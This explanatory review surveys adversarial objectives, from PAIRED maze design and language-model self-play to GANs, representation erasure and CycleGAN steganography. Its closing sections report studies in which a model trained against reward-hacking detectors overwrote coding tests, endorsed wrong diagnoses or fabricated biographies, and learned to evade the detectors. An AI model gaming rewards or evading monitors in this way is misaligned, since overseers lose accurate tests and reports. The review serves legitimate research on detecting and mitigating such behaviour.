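An adversary rewarded only for the learner's failure does best with the impossible maze. Under PAIRED, it does best with the maze that the learner could solve but hasn't yet. Both rules subtract the learner's score, B. Walling off the goal of the third maze lowers B by 0.1, which raises the reward by 0.1 if the reward contains nothing else. Under PAIRED, it also lowers the antagonist's score, G, by 0.8, so the reward falls by 0.7.

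The rule also rewards the adversary most for the easiest maze that the learner fails. An agent that reaches the goal scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps used / steps allowed), so an antagonist that needs 50 of 250 steps scores 0.82 and one that needs 200 scores 0.28. The adversary therefore does best with short mazes until the learner masters them, and then it has to build harder ones.

### PAIRED's experiments

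Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random levels and with an adversary rewarded only for the learner's failure. Only PAIRED's mazes kept getting longer while remaining solvable, and its learners solved longer mazes than the other learners did.

They then tested the agents on human-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five trained agents. PAIRED's agents solved a labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a harder maze in 18 percent. Agents trained against the failure-only adversary solved the labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and never solved the harder maze. Agents trained on random levels solved neither.

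In another experiment, each adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the researchers gradually raised the adversaries' strength over 300 rounds of training. Once at full strength, the adversary rewarded only for the robot's failure drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and the robots trained with it coped better with changes to their mass and friction.

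### Learners paid by regret

In an appendix, Dennis and colleagues also tried regret-based rewards for the two learners. Each learner's reward was its own score minus the other's best score on the same maze. The learners mastered less complex mazes with this reward than with the ordinary maze reward. The researchers suspect that noise was the cause, because each learner's reward now varied with the performance of another agent that it couldn't observe.

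Each learner attempted the maze separately, so neither could gain by sabotaging the other. Subtracting the other's best score was therefore much like subtracting a policy-gradient baseline. To avoid punishing a learner at the moment it reached the goal, the researchers divided that score by the number of steps allowed and subtracted the result at every step. A learner that finished in half the time lost only half as much, so it could reduce the total subtracted by being quick. This did no obvious harm, because the maze reward already favoured speed.

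The results don't settle which reward is better. The researchers used a separate set of validation mazes to choose settings for the tests on hand-designed mazes, and the version with regret-based rewards did best in validation. The 40 and 18 percent success rates come from that version.

### When the antagonist is no better

If the antagonist had also scored 0.1 on the solvable maze, PAIRED's reward would have been 0, the same as for an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues proved that the learner minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly do as well as they can against the learner. Without that joint condition, they could prove only that the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

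Two variants of PAIRED were designed to address the concern that an antagonist might get stuck and stop learning. One compared the best agent in a population with the population's average, and the other used whichever of two agents was currently better as the antagonist. Both did worse than ordinary PAIRED, perhaps because the adversary could no longer coordinate with a fixed partner.

In another design, the adversary went through the grid tile by tile and could fill all of it with walls. Its learners solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main design. Dennis and colleagues think this adversary's early, random mazes were mostly impossible, so both learners scored zero and the adversary received no signal about how to improve.

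### Regret that training can't reduce

Even an exact measure of regret can direct training to levels where the agent can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0 on average. The best policy for either maze alone earns 1, so the agent's regret is 1 however long it trains. In ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9, regret can't exceed 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, and the agent stops improving on the others.

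They also built a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent can see which one, and in others it has to guess for ten times the stakes. Guessing loses about 9.7 points on average, while the correct lever would win 10, so the regret (the gap between the two) is nearly 20. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2. A method that trained on the highest-regret levels spent almost all its time on the guessing levels, and its agents failed even when they could see the answer.

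Beukman and colleagues' fix, ReMiDi, trains the agent in rounds. After each round it excludes levels that the agent can't distinguish from those it has already trained on, and it tries to preserve the agent's behaviour on the earlier levels. Agents trained this way chose the visible lever every time. In a similar test with a simulated four-legged robot, ReMiDi scored 257 and the standard method scored −50.

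Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that existing methods measure regret imperfectly, so they are less likely to keep choosing the same levels. ReMiDi also requires information about which levels look alike to the agent, which may be impractical to work out in advance. Beukman and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Gur and colleagues, which describes cases where a regret-based adversary gains by building levels too hard to learn from.

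### Regret and the wrong goal

An agent may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner scores 0.999 on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But its regret on the remaining level is 1, and a regret-based adversary would choose that level repeatedly.

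Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if an agent can see which level it is in and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, it scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels. A policy that comes within ε of the best average score has no such guarantee when levels that reveal a misgeneralized goal are rare.

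In the cheese experiment, mice trained on random levels went to the corner unless about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all worked at 1 percent. The most flexible one, ACCEL, makes small edits to high-regret levels to produce more like them. With exact regret values, it worked in all three environments even with one revealing level in 100,000.

But designers usually have to estimate regret. A common estimate is the highest score the learner has reached on a level minus its current average. If the best possible score is 3 and a learner has always scored 1, its estimated regret is 0 and its true regret is 2. The learner's own poor scores keep the benchmark low, so the level appears to leave no room for improvement.

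This happened in an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the revealing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests, which made a high score by luck unlikely. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels.

### Language models that set their own problems

In a similar arrangement, a language model can write problems as the proposer and answer them as the solver, and training updates both roles. The setup is attractive because it supplies unlimited problems without human authors.

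If the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, a problem that the solver never gets right yields the maximum reward. The problem might be hard, but it might also omit a necessary fact, have a wrong answer key, or require the output of a program that prints something different on each run. Writing a broken problem takes less skill than writing a hard one with a right answer.

Many developers therefore reward problems of middling difficulty. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, give nothing for problems that the solver always fails or for the easiest 30 percent of each batch. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026), the reward peaks at a success rate of 75 percent. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, aim for problems that the solver gets right one to three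 times in eight. The main part of each reward is:

| Correct answers out of 8 | 1 − success rate | Bailey and colleagues | Mishra | Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25, or 0 if among the easiest | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bailey and colleagues' formula is close to PAIRED's, except that the solver also serves as the antagonist. The best score minus the average is 1 minus the success rate if at least one attempt succeeds, and zero if every attempt fails. A single success shows that the problem is solvable, provided the answer key is right.

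These rewards also work only if the solver's answers vary. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a method that made its answers nearly identical, it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer then received almost no reward and didn't learn.

### Seven versions of self-play

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, kept the riskier reward, 1 minus the success rate, and varied the rest of the system. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short Python programs and predict their output. They varied three things:

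- **The proposer's answer key.** It was either the program's real output or the output that the proposer claimed.
- **The solver's reward.** The solver earned 1 for matching the real output, or else the share of its 16 answers that agreed with each other.
- **The check on training data.** With the check on, a problem entered the training pool only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With it off, any readable problem could enter.

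They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language that the model had never seen. The language has 15 operators, and every accepted program has exactly one whole-number output, so none is ambiguous. The table gives the share of test problems solved after training. Before training, the model solved about 14 percent of the Python problems and 53 percent of the problems in the artificial language.

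| Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Check | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

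All three versions with the check improved at Python, even when the solver's reward ignored the truth. All four versions without it lost almost all their initial ability. The gains in the artificial language are less certain, because each test had only 150 problems.

The solvers failed for two different reasons. Those rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. On Python, their agreement reward approached 1 within about 200 steps while their accuracy approached 0. Those rewarded for the real output encountered more and more programs whose output depended on random ordering, rounding or side effects, so they could learn little from the reward. These solvers stayed near their starting level in the artificial language, which rules out such programs.

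The check therefore isn't always necessary to prevent collapse. An environment that can't produce ambiguous problems already does part of what the check does. Pu and colleagues claim that no reward they tested can replace the check. This holds for Python, but in the artificial language a truthful reward prevented collapse, though it didn't produce clear improvement.

### Why a better-informed proposer sped up collapse

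Python training collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims, in runs without the check and with a solver rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner, more clearly structured programs, which made it easier for the solver's 16 answers to converge. Since the solver's reward did not depend on the real output, nothing steered it towards the right answer.

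The reward formulas also give neither model an incentive to change once the solver gives the same wrong answer every time. The solver gets full reward for agreement, and the proposer gets full reward because the subtracted term, the solver's success rate, is zero.

The paradox appears only in how fast scores collapsed on Python, since both versions ended near zero. In the artificial language, the solver with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 38 percent against 18. With the check on, the same combination reached 67 percent on Python, so knowing the real outputs wasn't harmful in itself.

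### Letting some broken problems through

Pu and colleagues also tested a check that let through a fixed share of the problems it should have rejected. They used the version in which neither reward depended on the real output. When the check let through 5 percent of these problems, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was 65.1 percent when the check let through 20 percent, and 0.4 percent when it let through 40 percent.

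At the 40 percent leak, the model still averaged 33 percent, slightly above the untrained model, on a broader set of tests that included easier and less closely related problems. A developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. The gap between reward and accuracy gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires the real outputs.

In a further run, the check stayed strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5 percent leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 48 percent, compared with 69 percent when the check stayed strict throughout. But the run that leaked 5 percent from the start did almost as well as the strict one, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the drop.

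A strict check didn't sustain learning indefinitely either. Late in training, less than 1 percent of the proposer's problems entered the pool, and progress stalled once the solver had exhausted the problems already there.

### Solvable problems that teach little

A reward for middling difficulty excludes impossible problems, but a proposer can still earn it by reusing a few ideas. Mishra studied this in R-Zero, a 2025 self-play method that rewards problems that split the solver's answers and penalises repeated wording. Mishra sorted the problems into 128 topic clusters and found that the untrained model's covered 89 of them, while R-Zero's covered 65. One cluster held 951 problems, nearly all about when one polynomial divides another.

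Mishra's repair, Prism, multiplies the difficulty reward by a bonus for neglected topics. A problem in a cluster that the proposer hasn't visited earns up to six times the basic reward, and one in a cluster with an average number of visits earns about 2.8 times. Prism's problems covered 107 clusters, partly because the bonus rewards coverage of the same clusters used to measure it. The solver's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 79.6 to 81.0 percent, a difference of seven problems. With two of the three other bonus weights that Mishra tried, accuracy was lower than R-Zero's.

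Wolf and colleagues found a similar narrowing in coding puzzles. To save time, they based the proposer's reward on a small classifier that predicts difficulty from a frozen model's internal activity. Tests with a real solver showed that the share of problems in the target difficulty range had risen from 10 to 20 percent. But the share about sorting and ordering also rose, from 32 to about 74 percent. Rewarding the lower of two classifiers' predictions reduced that share only to 69 percent, and the share in the target range fell to 17 percent.

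Bailey and colleagues used a proposer that wrote theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to help a solver with 3,323 target theorems. When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, its theorems became convoluted. Long theorems with many alternatives joined by "or" rose from under 10 percent of the total to more than 80 percent, and the part to be proved became nearly ten times as long as in the target theorems. The solver had more solvable problems to train on, but it didn't solve more of its targets.

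They fixed this by adding a third role, the Guide, a copy of the original model that scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to a target the solver hasn't yet solved. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score, so a convoluted problem gets little reward even if its difficulty suits the solver. With the Guide, the problems stayed about as short and simple as the targets. Curves fitted to the results suggest that the solver would eventually solve 67.1 percent of its targets, compared with 65.5 percent without the Guide. This 1.6-point difference is small, given that the fitted limit can shift by about 1.1 points depending on which data the researchers include.

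Freezing the proposer also prevented the drift into convoluted theorems, but the solver soon mastered the problems a frozen proposer could write and ended up behind both other versions. The Guide doesn't learn either. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they read the proposer's problems and noted their faults. The Guide's scores remained high through the main run, but the researchers expect that harder targets will require a Guide that learns which problems help.

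## Does fooling an adversary remove what it was looking for?

Fooling an adversary does not necessarily remove what it was looking for. In an adversarial loss, one network learns to detect some information, and training penalises a second network whenever the detector succeeds. The second network can lower the penalty either by removing the information or by making it undetectable to that particular detector. In the best-known test, the detector ended up doing no better than chance, yet a new detector of the same design still recovered some of the information.

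### Generative adversarial networks

The best-known adversarial loss comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator turns random numbers into images, and an adversary, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. The discriminator learns to raise the following quantity, and the generator learns to lower it:

V = E[log D(x)] over real images + E[log(1 − D(x))] over generated images

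Here V is the penalty B, and the harm H is the remaining difference between generated and real images.

For a given generator, the best possible discriminator answers

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The generator can therefore reach the minimum, −log 4 (about −1.386), only by reproducing the real distribution exactly, so B tracks H when the adversary is optimal.

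Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, but the generator draws only cats. The best discriminator gives dogs a probability of 1 of being real and cats 1/3, so V is −0.955, and the generator can lower it by drawing dogs too. A discriminator that can't tell cats from dogs does best by answering 1/2 every time. V is then −1.386, the same as for a perfect generator.

The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before each change to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternated single updates of the two networks, because training the discriminator fully each time would take too much computation.

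### Discriminators of limited size

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator can fool a discriminator of limited size even when its images are distributed very differently from the real ones. The generator needs only a limited number of distinct images, and that number grows only slightly faster than the size of the discriminator.

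Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for this lack of variety in trained networks. Their test relies on the birthday paradox: among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator can produce N equally likely images, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. With two of the three methods they tried on faces, batches of about 400 contained near-duplicates at least half the time. That suggests those generators could produce at most about 160,000 different faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the training set.

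The duplicates didn't closely match any training photograph, so the generators weren't just copying. Variety grew with the size of the discriminator and then levelled off. The test is rough, since a generator that produced one face very often would also produce duplicates. But it supports the point in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that a low score from a limited discriminator may mean either that the match is real or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference.

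### Gradient reversal

An adversary can also help remove information from a network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) wanted classifiers trained on one kind of data to work on another, such as training on labelled film reviews and then judging book reviews. An encoder computes the representation, a label predictor uses it to judge the review, and a domain classifier uses it to tell film reviews from book reviews.

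The encoder and label predictor minimise

L_label − λL_domain

while the domain classifier minimises L_domain. Each L is a prediction error, so the encoder gains when the domain classifier does badly. To train all three together, Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but reverses the sign of the gradient on its way back. The encoder then moves in the direction that makes films and books harder to tell apart.

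According to the theory behind the method, the error on book reviews is at most the error on film reviews, plus a measure of how well the two kinds of review can be separated, plus allowances for sample size and for the possibility that no single classifier does well on both. The measure is about 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of the best domain classifier, which tries to tell film reviews from book reviews. It is 1.6 if that classifier is wrong 10 percent of the time and 0 if it is wrong half the time.

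The guarantee covers only the types of domain classifier considered, which must include everything the label predictor could compute. It also requires the best classifier of those types, because a poorly trained one has a higher error ε, which makes the limit look lower than it is.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether gradient reversal removes the information that its adversary fails to detect. In one experiment, a network learned to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis. The adversary was trained to predict from the network's representation whether the writer was Black or white. Earlier researchers had inferred the race labels from wording and location. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

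After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets. The adversary was right 49.0 percent of the time and the attacker 56.0 percent. Without adversarial training, an attacker was right 64.5 percent of the time.

Adversarial training therefore removed a little over half of the attacker's advantage over guessing, although the adversary's score suggested it had removed all of the advantage. B had fallen further than H, as the exploitation condition requires. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder hadn't seen, the attacker did even better, at 59.7 percent.

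One likely reason is that the adversary was trained against an encoder that kept changing, while the attacker was trained on a finished one. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words. They suggest that training seldom updated the representations of such words, so those representations still revealed the writer's group.

They tried several ways to strengthen the adversary. The table shows how often an attacker was right afterwards. For gender and age, the network's main task was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user.

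| Adversary during training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One, standard size | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, about 27 times as wide | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| Two, standard size | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Five, standard size | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Five adversaries with different random starting weights worked best, but they didn't remove everything. Accuracy at predicting emojis also fell, from 67.4 percent without an adversary to 63.8 percent. With ten adversaries, the network couldn't learn its main task at all. Restarting the adversary from random weights at intervals didn't help further.

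### Does the leak carry over to new data?

An attacker can also make a leak look larger than it is by learning coincidences in one dataset. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments, then tested the attackers on other text datasets.

After adversarial training, the attacker predicted gender correctly 53.7 percent of the time on unused tweets from the original dataset and between 48.3 and 52.6 percent of the time on five other collections. The age attacker scored 53.5 percent on the original dataset and about 50 percent on hotel reviews and social media posts, but 55.1 percent on blogs. Attackers on the network trained without an adversary also did little better than guessing on most new collections.

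The gender and age leaks therefore mostly reflected patterns specific to the original dataset, and would seldom affect decisions about new people. Barrett and colleagues didn't retest race, where the leak did extend to new tweets from the same source. The adversary's score is still not trustworthy, because a new attacker could recover information from the same data on which the adversary had failed. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing attackers on new samples and on other kinds of text.

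### Calculating the removal

Instead of training an adversary, a developer can calculate what to remove. *LEACE* (2023) does this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. It proves that such classifiers can't use a representation to achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (such as the log loss commonly used in training), if and only if every group has the same average representation.

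*LEACE* also gives a formula for the smallest linear change that makes the averages equal. If the groups differ on average in only one feature, and that feature is uncorrelated with the others, the formula replaces it with its overall average for everyone. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, which came before LEACE and instead trains a linear edit against a linear adversary.

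The guarantee doesn't extend to other classifiers. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and members of group A are equally likely to have (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while members of group B are equally likely to have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so *LEACE* changes nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every member of A and −1 for every member of B, which identifies the group exactly. Even a straight line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies 75 percent of people correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss.

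*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erased representations with nonlinear attackers. It describes methods that aim to make the whole representation independent of the attribute, and SPLINCE, a method that equalises the averages while preserving the representation's linear relationship to the main task.

### Photographs hidden in maps

Information can also survive in an output that looks free of it. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Discriminators penalised images that didn't look real. A second penalty measured how far a photograph changed after a round trip through both networks:

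‖G(F(x)) − x‖

A real map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs fit the same map, and a network couldn't recover these details from an ordinary one. Yet G reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a map that showed the area as solid grey.

F had encoded the details in faint, fine-grained variations in the map's colours. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast, they saw a signal that a real map lacked. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph nearly as much as far stronger noise did, and JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction.

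An optimal discriminator would have detected the signal, since it made the generated maps differ from real ones. But the discriminator in training evidently didn't prevent the signal. The round-trip penalty also rewarded both networks for using it, and G became more sensitive to faint changes as training went on.

One repair is to remove the part of the image that carries the hidden information. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) does this by removing the finest detail from images of cell nuclei that CycleGAN generates. Some real detail inside the nuclei is lost too, but the researchers considered it unimportant for their task. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra layer for the missing details, so that the network wouldn't need to hide them in the picture.

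### Penalties from a reward-hacking detector

Developers can also discourage reward hacking with a detector that checks the model's answers during training and lowers the reward for any it flags. Unlike the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, the detector usually stays fixed while the model learns. The harm H is the hacking that occurs, and B is the hacking the detector flags.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied such penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using the small language model Qwen3-4B. In three tasks with flawed rewards, the model could overwrite the tests for coding problems, agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis for partial reward, or fill a biography with false details. The two detectors were a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge, which is a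 larger language model that reads the answer. The researchers ran each version ten times.

Models can learn to evade a detector instead of giving up the behaviour it is meant to catch. On the coding task, most runs with a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking. The model's ability to solve problems honestly ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. Both results were far below the level it reached when trained without the loophole.

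High accuracy before training didn't prevent this. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that made random mistakes, which have no pattern for a model to learn. At 70 and 90 percent accuracy, the simulated detectors did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher initial accuracy.

The incentive to hack depended heavily on the detector's accuracy during training. A successful hack earned 3.5 points and a flagged answer lost 3. Against the simulated 90 percent detector, a hack was therefore worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, hacking would again earn more than honest attempts once the detector caught fewer than 75 percent of hacks.

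### What lowered hacking, and at what cost

Larger penalties reduced hacking on the coding task but could also ruin the model. A penalty half the size of the reward for a correct answer didn't reduce hacking. When the penalty had twice the weight of that reward and rose with the detector's score, in 40 percent of runs the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

A stronger judge helped more. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the model solved 19.4 percent of problems honestly after training, compared with 12.7 percent with the weaker Qwen3 235B. Easier training problems helped even without a detector, because the model could earn more reward honestly. On the easy set, 60 percent of runs ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hard set.

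Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, so the model gets less information about what the detector flags. They recommend screening for probes, although some runs with it still ended in hacking. With judges, it had no advantage over penalties.

They then combined these changes on the other two tasks. They made the detectors flag more answers, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. The table compares hacking rates with those in training without a detector:

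| Task | Detector | Simple penalty | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower |

On medical questions, both detectors reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the flawed reward. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. On biographies, the probe caught only about 30 percent of the hacks that appeared during training. Across the three tasks, no method reliably eliminated hacking without some loss of performance.

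### Keeping some detectors out of training

A developer can keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result. These should be more reliable because the model isn't rewarded for satisfying them, but they can still lose accuracy. In three coding runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43 percent, and that of three judges kept out of training dropped by 30 to 34 percent. With so few runs the estimates are imprecise, and for one judge the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 48 percent. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might do better.

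A separate detector is therefore a good check only if its mistakes differ from those of the detector used in training. The attacker in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment had an advantage over these judges because the researchers trained it on the finished network with the correct labels. Doing the same for reward hacking requires a sample of reliably labelled answers. Wong and colleagues could label theirs because they had chosen the loopholes, but a developer who doesn't know which loopholes exist has to find the hacks first.
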